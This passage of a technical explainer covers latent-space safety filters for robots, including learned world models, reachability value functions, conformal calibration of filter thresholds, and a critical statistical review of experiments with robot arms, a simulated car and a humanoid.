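If the margin function changes gradually across states, the value function therefore does too, but the condition on L is demanding. With their discount factor of 0.995, L must be below 1.005, so the distance between two states can grow by at most half a percent per step. They acknowledge that contact between objects can weaken the bound and that its assumptions are not guaranteed to hold in a latent space. The result is better treated as a reason to try smoother margins than as a guarantee for the robot arm.

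Their remedy is a *gradient penalty*, which penalizes the classifier when its slope differs from a small target value at random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states. Another term pushes the margins of the safe and failed groups apart. Adding the same amount to every margin would not change that term, so training still includes the hinge loss to keep the zero level at the edge of the failure set. The hinge loss can now use δ = 0 because the other terms already rule out a constant output.

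This requires no extra labels. For a simulated car, the largest change in ℓ between consecutive time steps fell from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, and the classifier remained about as accurate. The smoother margin matters most for filters that adjust an action slightly, since they must compare many actions that are all more or less safe.

### Solving the recursion in imagined rollouts

With a world model and a margin function, the recursion becomes

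V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the next latent state and E is the average over the next states that the world model predicts. DINO-WM makes only one prediction, so no average is needed. For training, Nakamura and colleagues discount the recursion as in the state-based methods. The update is still a contraction, because averaging cannot widen the gap between two candidate value functions. They set γ to 0.9999, so discounting hides only failures that are thousands of steps away.

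The program never moves the robot at this stage. It trains on trajectories that the world model predicts, which researchers call *imagined rollouts*. Two networks learn from them: a *critic* Q(z, a), which estimates the value of taking action a in z and then acting as safely as possible, and the safety policy. For the robot arm, the training runs roughly as follows:

1. Pick a random observation from the recordings and encode it.
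2. Choose an action with the current safety policy and predict the next latent state.
3. Store the latent state, its margin, the action and the next latent state.
4. Train the critic towards (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), Q(z′, a′) }, where a′ is the safety policy's action in z′.
5. Adjust the safety policy so that it chooses actions to which the critic gives higher values.
6. Continue from the predicted state, and start again from another recording after a fixed number of steps.

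Suppose the robot has just yanked the bag upwards. Nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ is 0.8, but the critic assigns the next state a value of −0.6 even under the safety policy. The target for the present state is then also about −0.6. Negative values thus spread backwards from frames that show sweets on the table to earlier frames that still look fine. The car has only three possible actions, so its program compares all of them and needs no separate policy network.

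A rollout has to start from an encoded observation because an arbitrary vector of 544 numbers usually doesn't correspond to any scene the world model has seen. Nakamura and colleagues stop each rollout after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the recorded data, and the follow-up study stops after eight steps.

For the car, 25 steps last 1.25 seconds, but V can cover a longer period because the training target at the last step includes the critic's estimate for the next state. The critic learns that estimate from rollouts that start from other recordings. This works only if the recordings include such later states, which is another reason to record complete failures.

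Even short rollouts can contain prediction errors. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that errors can accumulate over imagined trajectories and that optimization can favour actions with overly optimistic predictions. Suppose three actions all lead to a true value of −0.2, but the predicted values are −0.5, −0.2 and +0.1. The maximum is +0.1, so a single error makes the state look safe. Choosing the action with the highest predicted value can thus create an optimistic bias even when the errors average zero.

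The critic also learns mainly about actions that the safety policy takes. If that policy never grasps the bag, the critic has little basis for evaluating a task policy that does. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore generate half of the rollouts with a task policy. This makes the critic more accurate for the actions it will check, but engineers need a suitable task policy before they can train the filter.

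### What averaging over outcomes hides

The average in the recursion replaces the worst-case disturbance of the classical theory. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of leading to a state with value −1 and a 90% chance of leading to one with value +0.5. Its average value is

0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.35

so the action passes as safe, although it spills the bag one time in ten. In this example the average becomes negative only when the chance of failure exceeds one third. Requiring a value above zero helps somewhat. For the simulated blocks, Nakamura and colleagues required more than 0.4, which would stop this action but allow one with a 5% chance of failure.

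The recursion does account for repeated risks. If the robot has to take such a 10% risk four times in a row, the value before the first is slightly negative, and the chance of failing at some point is 34%. A positive V therefore means that the predicted outcomes are good enough on average, and no longer guarantees that the robot can avoid failure. The chance of failure that a positive V allows depends on how the classifier happens to scale its margins.

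Nakamura and colleagues mention two alternatives to the average that are more cautious. *Worst-of-N* draws N predictions and uses the lowest value. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) averages only the worst share of the outcomes.

| Rule | Value of the example action |
|---|---|
| Average of all outcomes | +0.35 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | +0.20 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | −0.25 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −1 |
| Worst of 10 samples | −1 in 65% of cases, otherwise +0.5 |

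If the chance of failure is 10%, taking the worst of 10 sampled outcomes misses the failure about a third of the time. If the chance is 1%, it misses the failure about nine times out of ten. Drawing more samples helps, but it also makes it more likely that one of them is a prediction error.

Seo and Bajcsy search for the bad outcome instead of waiting for a sample to hit it. A separate network shifts the world model's predicted distribution so as to lower V, and the safety policy learns to act against it. This restores the game between control and disturbance:

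V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of min over f in F of E[V(z′)] }

F is a set of plausible distributions f for the next latent state. Each f must be close to the model's prediction and produce latent states that resemble those in the training data. Conformal calibration on held-out trajectories sets the thresholds for both conditions.

Seo and Bajcsy compared the rules on two versions of a Dubins car whose true worst-case unsafe sets they could compute on a grid. In one version, a disturbance could reverse the steering at any step, and in the other it could push the car at up to 0.3 m/s along each axis.

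| Rule | Reversed steering: unsafe states labelled safe | Reversed steering: safe states labelled unsafe | Pushes: unsafe states labelled safe | Pushes: safe states labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.0% | 0.6% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Worst of 10 | 2.6% | 5.7% | 1.7% | 16.2% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 9.5% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| Calibrated search | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |

Averaging does particularly badly with the pushes. They were random in the training data and largely cancelled out, whereas the true unsafe set is computed as if every push takes the worst possible direction. That standard may be too strict for a robot that faces random pushes. Worst-of-10 misses the fewest unsafe states but rules out many safe ones. The calibrated search balances these two errors better, but this depends on keeping the predictions plausible. When Seo and Bajcsy dropped the requirement that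 latent states resemble the training data, the share of safe states labelled unsafe rose to 38% with reversed steering and 76% with the pushes.

These rules all need a model that predicts a distribution, so none of them applies directly to DINO-WM. DINO-WM also hides uncertainty because it is trained to minimize squared error, and the single prediction that minimizes this error is the average of the possible outcomes. If the same pull sometimes spills the bag and sometimes does not, the predicted latent state lies between the two results and may resemble neither.

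### The guarantees that no longer hold

Nakamura and colleagues write that if training found the exact solution, the robot would do its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". This may not protect the real robot, because several assumptions of the classical theory no longer hold.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability requires the state to contain everything needed to predict what happens next, but a latent state contains at most what the encoder has taken from the observations. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment with a bag of sweets, the cameras cannot see where the sweets lie inside the bag. The researchers think this is a large part of why their filter sometimes lets one or two fall out. They also show a more serious spill in which neither camera could see the open end of the bag.

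Latent-space safety filters replace a dynamics formula that has a bounded disturbance with a learned model whose error has no known bound. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) explains how such errors pass into the value function V. If the model predicts a harmless outcome for a dangerous action, V is too high and the filter intervenes too late. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that the filter relies on the model's predictions both during training and when checking an action, so the same error can cause mistakes at both stages.

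Engineers used to specify the failure set exactly, but in a latent space a classifier learns it from examples. The classifier can mislabel a scene, especially one unlike those examples, and the recursion will use the wrong label as if it were correct.

Refining a grid brings the computed value function V closer to the true one, but reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the solution of the latent recursion.

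Seo and Bajcsy prove that the exact solution of their worst-case recursion never overestimates safety for any dynamics in the set F. The proof assumes that the latent state is sufficient for prediction and that F contains the true dynamics. Calibration ensures the second assumption only with a chosen probability and for situations like those in the calibration data. The network that searches for the worst case may also fail to find it.

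A proof about latent states does not automatically apply to the robot, but Mootz and colleagues describe two safety margins that can extend it. One covers the prediction error of the latent dynamics, and the other covers the differences among real states that the encoder maps to the same latent state. If one of these states has a safety value of 0.3 and another's value is 0.5 lower, the second is unsafe at −0.2, yet the filter treats both alike. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which engineers do not have for something like a bag of sweets.

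Testing is harder too, because the only simulator may be the world model itself. A test inside it would show only that V is consistent with the model's predictions, so an independent test has to use the real robot. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a spill, and the result would apply only to bags and starting positions like those tested.

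## Deciding when and how the filter overrides the robot

In the experiments with the bag of sweets, the latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues checked the robot's actions 15 times a second. Each check had five steps:

1. Encode the latest camera images and the robot's own measurements as a latent state z.
2. Take the action proposed by the task policy or by a person steering the arm remotely.
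3. Predict the next latent state z′ for that action.
4. Compute V(z′).
5. If V(z′) is above a threshold ε, execute the proposed action. Otherwise, execute the safety policy's action for z.

The filter needs to predict only one step ahead because V(z′) already assumes the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It checks V(z′) because V(z) doesn't depend on the action the task policy proposes. If V(z) is positive and V(z′) is negative, the filter has to refuse the action now, because waiting for V(z) to turn negative would be one step too late.

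An override lasts one step. The task policy then proposes another action and regains control as soon as a proposal passes the check. Engineers call this a *least-restrictive* filter because it replaces only proposals that fail.

### Why the threshold is above zero

If V were exact and the robot reacted instantly, ε could be zero. Nakamura and colleagues note that practitioners use positive thresholds to allow for numerical errors and delays, and they set ε to 0.4 for the simulated blocks and 0.3 for the real arm. At 15 checks a second, a car moving at 4 m/s travels 27 cm between checks, so braking one check late lowers V by 27 cm.

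In the earlier braking example, V started at 1 and fell by 0.4 with every step at constant speed. A threshold of 0.3 makes the filter intervene one step sooner. It allows the step to 0.6 but not the one to 0.2, so the car starts braking with 60 cm to spare instead of 20 cm.

If V is exact, raising the threshold preserves the guarantee. The safest action never lowers V, so if V starts above the threshold, the safety policy can keep it there. However, a higher threshold makes the filter block some safe actions. If V is learned, the safety policy may fail to keep it above the threshold.

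In a latent space, the threshold is on the classifier's scale, so 0.3 can be strict for one classifier and lax for another. If V jumps from 0.9 to −0.9 at the boundary, thresholds of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 all give nearly the same filter.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee et al., 2021) points out that switching at the last moment can make a robot move jerkily. Switching also discards the harmless part of an action. If a robot pulls an open bag upwards and sideways, only the upward part may be dangerous, but the filter replaces both.

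A smoother filter looks for the smallest change that makes the action acceptable. It cannot simply forbid every action that lowers V, because a car 50 m from the wall could then never drive towards it. Instead, it lets V fall by at most a fixed share per step:

V(next state) ≥ α · V(current state)

where α is at least 0 and below 1. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the proposal. If V is positive now, it cannot become negative on the next step.

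The table compares the two filters for a car moving at 4 m/s, with a task policy designed to hold this speed. Each time step is 0.1 s, α is 0.8, and the switching filter has a threshold of zero.

| Distance to wall | V | Braking with the switching filter | Braking with the smooth filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 m | 2.0 | none | none |
| 5.5 m | 1.5 | none | 0.5 m/s² |
| 5.0 m | 1.0 | none | 1.0 m/s² |
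| 4.5 m | 0.5 | none | 1.5 m/s² |
| 4.2 m | 0.2 | 2.0 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| 4.0 m | 0.0 | 2.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |

A higher α makes the smooth filter start earlier. With α = 0.9, it would begin to brake 8 m from the wall. With α = 0, it starts as late as the switching filter but brakes only as hard as necessary, which is about half the maximum at V = 0.2.

### Control barrier functions and reachability

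A function is a *control barrier function* (CBF) if it is positive only in states that are not failures and some action always satisfies such a condition. In continuous time, the condition limits how fast the function may fall. For many robots, the state's rate of change is linear in the action, so the condition is linear too. Finding the closest acceptable action is then a *quadratic program*, an optimization problem that a computer can solve at every control step.

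Finding a valid barrier function is the hard part. The distance to the wall is not a valid one. For a car moving at 5 m/s and 3 m from the wall, holding speed for 0.1 s reduces the distance by 0.5 m, and α = 0.8 allows a reduction of 0.6 m. The filter would approve the action even though the car needs more than 6 m to stop. Engineers often design barrier functions by hand for a particular robot. According to Choi and colleagues, these functions usually cover only part of the largest safe set and may require more than the robot's motors or brakes can deliver.

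Reachability supplies a barrier function directly, namely V. Since the safest action never lowers V, some action always meets the condition, whatever the value of α, and V is non-negative throughout the largest safe set. However, the classical definition requires a function with a gradient everywhere, and V often has kinks. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert, 2025) removes this requirement for systems without a disturbance by imposing the condition only in the weaker sense used for viscosity solutions. It proves that the functions meeting this weaker condition are exactly the continuous functions that keep the robot in the safe set and limit how fast it approaches the edge. It also shows that taking the larger of two such functions at each state gives another, so engineers can combine barrier functions that they have checked separately.

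Choi and colleagues build the permitted rate of decline into the reachability problem itself. In their *control barrier-value function*, a margin t seconds ahead counts e^(ct) times as much, where c is the permitted rate. With c = 0.5, a margin of 0.5 m three seconds ahead counts as 2.2 m, and one of −0.5 m counts as −2.2 m. The signs stay the same, so the safe set does too. The variational inequality gains one term:

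min{ ℓ − B, ∂B/∂t + H + c·B } = 0

where B replaces V, including in the slopes that enter H. With c = 0, this is the ordinary reachability equation, and a filter that applies its condition everywhere never lets V fall. In a simulation of an object with limited acceleration and a disturbance, the filtered object reached its target with c = 0.5 but not with c = 0. The function still has to come from a grid or an approximation, so it is no easier to compute in many dimensions.

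### Smooth correction in a latent space

For latent states, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues evaluate each possible action a with the trained critic Q(z, a). Their filter looks for the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α · (V(z) − ε)

With V(z) = 0.65, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.85, an action needs a value of at least 0.56 to pass. A quadratic program cannot find such an action because Q is a neural network, so the filter checks 7,600 candidates, nearly half of which lie between the task policy's action and the safety policy's. Some candidates change only one direction of movement, so the filter can remove an upward pull and keep the sideways motion. If no candidate passes, the robot executes the safety policy's action.

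The critic evaluates candidates without predicting the next latent state for each one. It evaluated all 7,600 in about 10 ms, while the world model took 115 ms for 30 and ran out of memory at 50. A robot running at 15 Hz has 67 ms for each cycle.

A value function learned by reinforcement learning may work for switching but be unsuitable for this search. One reason is the abrupt classifier margin described earlier. If the critic scores every candidate 0.9 until just before the boundary, they all pass and the filter corrects nothing. One step later most of them fail together, so the smooth filter behaves much like a switch.

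The critic also needs to be accurate for actions the safety policy would never take, because a smooth filter searches among thousands of actions and may select one whose value is wrong. Errors about such actions matter less in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the critic is mainly used to improve the policy. Common remedies for values that are too high push them down, which can improve the policy without making the critic accurate.

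Tests on the robot arm support both explanations. In one test, the arm held the closed end of the bag and repeatedly tried to lift it diagonally. The switching filter allowed little movement in any direction, while the smooth filter slid the bag along the table. A version whose critic had learned only from the safety policy's actions moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

In another test, a task policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grasps tried to pick up the bag 60 times with each filter, from three kinds of starting position.

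| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth, abrupt margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth, gradual margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter stopped the spills but did not make the robot more likely to complete the task. With a gradual margin, the smooth filter guided the arm to a safe grasp in many of these cases. All the remaining failures to lift came from one kind of starting position, from which the task policy grasped the bag safely only some of the time. There, the filter's corrections could move the arm into situations the policy had not learned to handle.

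The benefit also appeared in a simulated Dubins car. With gradual margins, both filters prevented every collision in 100 runs, but the smooth filter changed the steering by 45% less on average when it intervened. With abrupt margins, the reduction was only 13%.

### Planning with the value function as a constraint

Both kinds of filter correct an action after the task policy proposes it, whereas a planner can use V while it is still choosing a route. In *model predictive control*, the planner finds the best actions for a short period, executes the first and plans again. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that V be at least ε at the end of each plan.

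This removes the weakness of short predictions. The half-second simulation of the braking car ended 1.25 m from the wall without a collision, but the car was still moving at 3 m/s and needed 2.25 m to stop. V was therefore −1, and the planner would have rejected the plan.

If V is exact and the starting state is safe, the planner can always find another valid plan by keeping the unused part of the previous plan and adding the safety policy's action at the end. Wang and colleagues prove this property, called *recursive feasibility*, for plans of any length.

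The method was tested on a robot arm with 14 state variables and limited motor torque, which had to carry a heavy load around an obstacle. A neural network supplied V. With a horizon of 0.24 s, the constrained planner avoided collisions in 80% of 100 simulated trials, compared with 53% for the same planner without the constraint. A smooth filter using the same V also reached 80%, and did slightly better than the constrained planner at three of the four longer horizons. On the real arm, with an obstacle that existed only in software, the constrained planner avoided it in eight of ten trials, the filter in four and the unconstrained planner in three. Ten trials are too few to establish that the constrained planner is better than the filter.

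The constrained planner failed in 83 simulated trials across all horizons. In 72 of them, the solver had first failed to satisfy the requirement on V, although the arm was still in the learned safe set. A higher ε simply makes a switching filter intervene more often, but it can make a planner fail because the stricter constraint can be harder to satisfy and make the solver unstable.

### Calibrating the threshold

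A threshold chosen by hand, such as 0.3, has no known error rate. *Conformal calibration* sets the threshold from examples of dangerous actions so that the filter accepts a dangerous action with at most a chosen probability. Mootz and colleagues apply this to the simulated ball in a maze, where the filter brakes the ball whenever it refuses an action. They define a *hazard* as an action after which braking can no longer prevent contact with a wall or the block. A classifier scores each action, with higher scores for more dangerous actions. A filter based on V could use −V as its score.

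For an acceptance rate of at most 2%, the procedure is as follows:

1. Finish training the encoder and the classifier, and do not change them again.
2. Collect n hazards that played no part in the training, all from states where braking would still have worked.
3. Compute their scores and sort them from lowest to highest. The lowest scores belong to the hazards that look safest.
4. Multiply 0.02 by n + 1 and round down to get a whole number k.
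5. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold, and refuse every action that scores at least as high.

With 598 hazards, 0.02 × 599 is 11.98, which rounds down to 11, so the threshold is the 11th smallest score. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts it only if its score is among the lowest 11, which has a probability of 11/599, or 1.8%. This holds even for a poor classifier, although a poor one will usually refuse more safe actions.

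The procedure needs at least 49 hazards, because 0.02 × 50 is exactly 1. With fewer, k is zero and there is no threshold. With only 49, a single score sets the threshold. The 2% is an average over all the sets of hazards that the engineers might have collected, so a filter calibrated on one particular set can accept more than 2% of new hazards. The chance that it accepts more than 4% is 13.5% with 49 hazards and falls to about one in a thousand with 598.

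In the maze, Mootz and colleagues took one hazard from each of 598 episodes. Several from the same episode would probably have been similar and added less information. On new episodes with random actions, their three calibrated filters accepted between 1.8% and 2.1% of hazards. Permitting the filter to accept fewer hazards makes it refuse more safe actions. With the separate safety encoder, it refused 7% of safe actions when the permitted rate was 10%, 16% at 2% and 28% at 0.2%. The calibration procedure does not limit these refusals, which depend on what information the latent state retains.

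Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, calibrated a filter on a real arm that tilts an opaque bottle of rice. The filter simulates the next 16 actions in the world model, without using V, and blocks them if the predicted probability of a spill reaches a threshold at any point. They recorded 50 spills and chose a permitted miss rate of 12%. Since 0.12 × 51 is 6.12, they set the threshold at the sixth lowest probability predicted for those spills. The threshold was 0.24 for a model with a camera and a touch sensor, but only 0.02 for a camera-only model, which had often assigned very low spill probabilities to actions that caused a spill. In 50 new trials with a filled bottle, each filter let seven spills through, or 14%, close to the target.

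### What the calibrated rate does not cover

The 2% applies to each hazard, so the risk grows with the number of hazards the task policy proposes. If the filter accepts each of 50 independent hazards with a probability of 2%, the chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Reducing this to 2% would require a rate of about 0.04% per hazard, and so about 2,500 held-out hazards. The number of failures per hour depends on both the calibrated rate and how often the task policy proposes a hazard, which may be once a day for a careful policy or 50 times an hour for a reckless one.

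The rate is also an average over different kinds of hazard. In the maze, the filter on the ordinary world model's latent state accepted 1.8% of all hazards, but 15% of those that the block caused. A robot that mostly meets hazards the filter recognizes poorly will fail more often than expected from the calibration.

The calibration hazards must resemble those the robot meets in use. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and then let a planner steer the ball. A planner heading for a goal proposes different actions and reaches different states, so the 2% bound no longer applies. They leave extending the bound to future work. The filter with the separate encoder still reduced the share of episodes that ended in contact with a wall from 37% to 6%, and with the block from 11% to 1%.

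Collecting hazards by running the task policy itself, as Kim and colleagues did, brings the data closer to real use. But the filter changes which states the robot reaches. After an override, the robot may stay near the boundary of the safe set or hold an object in a way that no recording contains. Kim and colleagues ended each trial at the first override, so their 14% does not cover what happens afterwards.

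A smooth filter raises a further problem because it chooses the action itself, while calibration only limits the chance that a single proposed hazard passes. If 1,000 of the filter's candidate actions are hazards and 2% of them pass, its options include 20 dangerous actions, and one of them may be the closest to the proposal.

Refusing an action helps only if the backup is safe. The theorem by Mootz and colleagues limits the chance that the ball leaves the recoverable states on the next step, provided it starts in one of them and braking keeps it there. In all 2,500 simulated braking manoeuvres they checked, the ball came to rest without a later contact. A learned safety policy offers no such assurance. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a filter that used only colour images was supposed to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. Its safety policy left the pan there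 in 17 of 20 trials, and a better threshold would not have corrected that.

A fixed threshold also doesn't change when the world model's predictions get worse. Cao and Bansal instead adjust the filter's caution based on prediction errors measured while the robot runs.

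## What latent safety filters achieved in simulation and on robots

No one has proved that a latent safety filter keeps a real robot safe, so the evidence for using one comes from tests. Nakamura and colleagues tested latent safety filters on the Dubins car, the simulated blocks and the open bag of sweets. The true unsafe set is known only for the car. Its state has three entries, and formulas describe its dynamics and failure set, so a grid solver can label every state safe or unsafe.

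No such check is possible for the blocks. Describing the positions, orientations and velocities of three loose blocks takes 36 numbers, not counting the arm. The simulator can show that a block has fallen, but not whether a better action a moment earlier could have prevented the fall. The bag task has no simulator. In both cases the researchers could only compare how often the robot failed with and without the filter. A failure in such a test may have been caused by a wrong value function or may have been unavoidable, and a run without a failure may include needless overrides.

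### The car and its grid solution

The latent filter received a camera image and the car's heading. For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning method to train a second filter, which received the true state and margin function. They attribute any shortfall in the latent filter to its learned world model. The table compares both filters with the grid solution, with results given as shares of all states.

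| | Filter given the true state | Latent filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe states labelled safe | 77.1% | 75.9% |
| Unsafe states labelled safe | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Safe states labelled unsafe | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe states labelled unsafe | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |

The *F1 score* combines both kinds of error into one number, which is 1 if there are none. For the latent filter it is

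2 · 0.759 / (2 · 0.759 + 0.003 + 0.021) = 0.984

A high score is easy to get on this problem. The obstacle covers 19.6% of the area in which the car drove (0.79 of 4 m²), and the true unsafe set covers 22.0% of states. If the test states cover that area evenly, only about 2.4% of them are unsafe but not already failures. A check that made no predictions and labelled every state outside the obstacle safe would therefore score 0.985.

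The share of all states that are unsafe but labelled safe is more informative. The latent filter made this error on 0.3% of all states, so it recognized at least seven in eight of the difficult unsafe states. The filter with the true state made it on 1.1%, which could be almost half of the difficult unsafe states. The latent filter was also more cautious, ruling out 2.7% of the safe states, compared with 1.0% for the filter with the true state.

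A second test ran the two safety policies from 250 starting states in which, according to the grid solution, the car could still avoid the obstacle. The latent policy avoided it from 240 of them and the policy given the true state from 246. The latent policy's ten collisions were therefore its own errors, whereas an ordinary failure count could also include unavoidable collisions.

### Blocks that may be touched but not toppled

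In the block test, the arm may touch, push and tilt the red blocks on either side of the green one as long as neither red block falls. A filter that kept the arm away from the red blocks would make the task impossible.

In one recorded failure, the arm hit the red blocks about halfway through a 28-step sequence, and they slowly fell over. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they were down. This illustrates the distinction between the failure set and the unsafe set, learned here from images. But this is a single sequence, and nobody established that by step 14 the fall could no longer be prevented. An overly pessimistic value function would have given the same early warning.

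The main test had 50 runs for each filter, with the blocks shifted randomly by up to 5 cm in each direction. Nakamura and colleagues had trained the task policy with a reward for lifting the green block and a penalty for toppling a red one, and had tuned their weights to get a good policy. It still toppled a red block in 36% of runs.

They also tested SQRL, an earlier method whose critic estimates the risk of a future violation. The critic's training target is 1 once a block has fallen, and otherwise the discounted risk at the next step. SQRL's filter blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. SQRL used the same world model and classifier as the latent filter, so the comparison is between what the two critics learn.

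| Filter | Toppled a red block | 95% interval | Did not lift the green block | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 24–50% | 0% | 64% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 28% | 17–42% | 4% | 68% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 22% | 13–35% | 70% | 8% |
| Latent safety filter | 20% | 11–33% | 0% | 80% |

The intervals are calculations from the published percentages. If a share p of n runs failed, Wilson's formula gives the range of true failure rates that fit the result:

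( p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Ten failures in 50 runs thus fit a true rate anywhere from 11% to 33%.

The toppling rate was 16 percentage points lower with the filter, but the interval for that reduction runs from −2 to 32. Treated as two separate samples, the runs do not quite rule out that the filter had no effect. A test would need about 120 runs with the filter and 120 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 36% to 20%.

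The evidence may be stronger if every method started from the same 50 arrangements of blocks, because the test would then depend on how many arrangements had a different outcome with the filter. The published totals are consistent with the filter preventing eight failures and causing none, or preventing 11 and causing three. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.8% of the time in the first case and about 6% in the second.

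The latent filter and SQRL differed clearly only in how often the robot completed the task. With the stricter risk limit, SQRL toppled blocks about as rarely as the latent filter did, but it left the green block on the table in 35 of 50 runs, while the latent filter never did. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that their method is less sensitive to its settings. However, they report two risk limits for SQRL and only one threshold for their own filter, so the comparison does not test this conclusion.

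The latent filter still let the arm topple a block in ten runs. On their website, Nakamura and colleagues show a simulated run in which the filter accepted an unsafe action, and suggest the world model mispredicted the action's consequences.

### The open bag of sweets

All the experiments with the real bag used the same filter. In the first, a person steered the robot arm using a virtual-reality headset. Without the filter, the operator could grab the bag by its closed end, pull up sharply and empty it onto the table. When the filter was on, the same pull made the predicted value drop below the threshold, and the safety policy took over before the bag rose far enough to spill.

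When the operator held the bag badly, by its closed end, and moved it from side to side, the filter slowed the motion but let it continue. It did not intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end. Nakamura and colleagues give no counts for these trials.

The researchers then replaced the person with two *diffusion policies*, networks that learn from demonstrations to turn random noise into a sequence of movements. The weak policy learned from 100 demonstrations in which an expert lifted the bag by its closed end. The researchers had sealed the opening from the inside, so nothing fell out and the policy learned a dangerous grasp as if it were safe. The strong policy learned from 100 demonstrations of a safe grasp around the middle. Each policy ran 15 times with the filter and 15 times without it, and a run counted as a failure if even one sweet fell out.

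| Task policy | Spills without filter | 95% interval | Spills with filter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 | 48–89% | 4 of 15 | 11–52% |
| Strong | 1 of 15 | 1–30% | 1 of 15 | 1–30% |

For the weak policy, the difference is 47 percentage points, with an interval from 11 to 69. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur in about 3% of such experiments. This supports the claim that the filter reduces spills by this policy, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The paper's figure of 63.6% fewer failures is therefore a rough estimate, and it also depends on a task policy that the researchers designed to be unsafe.

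The filter also made the spills smaller. The weak policy alone often spilled about 85% of the bag's contents. With the filter, three of the four failures spilled a single sweet each, and the fourth spilled 24% of the contents.

The strong policy grasped and lifted the bag in all of its first 15 attempts, with or without the filter, so the filter did not noticeably interfere. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. A perfect record over 15 attempts is consistent with any true success rate above about 80%, and the filter could have changed the spill rate by up to 24 points in either direction.

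The researchers counted only runs in which the policy grasped the bag, and they do not report how often the filtered weak policy went on to lift it. In the later test by Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, the switching filter prevented spills but often kept the arm from lifting the bag. Zero spills in 60 trials is consistent with a true spill rate of up to 6%. For each of the three kinds of starting position, with 20 trials each, the limit is 16%.

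The switching filter went from four spills in 15 runs to none in 60 in the later test, but the reason is unclear because the researchers had changed the image features, the classifier, the critic's training, the task policy and the starting positions. The averages also depend on which starting positions the researchers chose, because most of the results were nearly all-or-nothing. Without a filter, for example, the arm spilled in all 20 trials from one kind of position and in none from another.

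These intervals account only for random variation between runs of the same trained networks. Retraining the world model and the value function could produce a filter with a different failure rate.

### A humanoid with a camera and a laser scanner

The master's thesis *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) tested filters on a Unitree G1, a walking robot 1.32 m tall with 29 joints. The filters check three commands, for forward speed, sideways speed and turning, while a separate program controls the joints to make the robot walk.

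This thesis returns to collision avoidance. The robot fails when an obstacle is less than 1 m away, and the margin function is the measured distance minus 1 m, so nobody has to label images. The thesis adds a comparison of sensors and a transfer from simulation to a real robot. One filter uses a camera, one uses LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances), and one uses both. The value function comes from reinforcement learning in a physics simulator. An optional world model predicts one step ahead.

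In simulation, the robot walked between random points in a 7 by 6 m area, usually with one or two plastic bins near its path. In the laboratory, Li used ten fixed arrangements with a bin placed so that the unfiltered robot would walk into it. Li tested each filter straight from the simulator and again after fine-tuning it on 157 recordings of the real robot under remote control. Fine-tuning changed the value function and the safety policy but not the encoders.

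| Sensors | Collisions in simulation | Collisions on the robot, before → after fine-tuning | Goals reached on the robot, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Camera | 30% | 8 → 5 of 10 | 2 → 4 of 10 |
| LiDAR | 20% | 3 → 1 of 10 | 5 → 7 of 10 |
| Both | 18% | 2 → 1 of 10 | 6 → 8 of 10 |

The simulation figures have a small inconsistency. Li counts a run as successful only if it has no collision, yet the unfiltered robot's 55% success rate and 49% collision rate add up to 104%.

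The robot clearly collided less often with the combined filter than without one, but one collision in ten runs fits a true rate of anywhere from 2% to 40%. The thesis concludes that combining the sensors works better than using either alone, but after fine-tuning, the combined filter and the LiDAR filter each had one collision and differed by a single completed run. The evidence against using the camera alone is stronger. Before fine-tuning, the camera-only filter had eight collisions and the combined filter had two, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time.

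Fine-tuning appears to help, though no single filter has enough runs to show it. Li also tested a version of each filter with a world model, and on the robot it differed from the version without one by at most one run in either count. Across all six versions, collisions fell from 25 to 13 in 60 runs with fine-tuning, and every version improved. The versions shared the same arrangements and recordings, so their improvements are not independent evidence.

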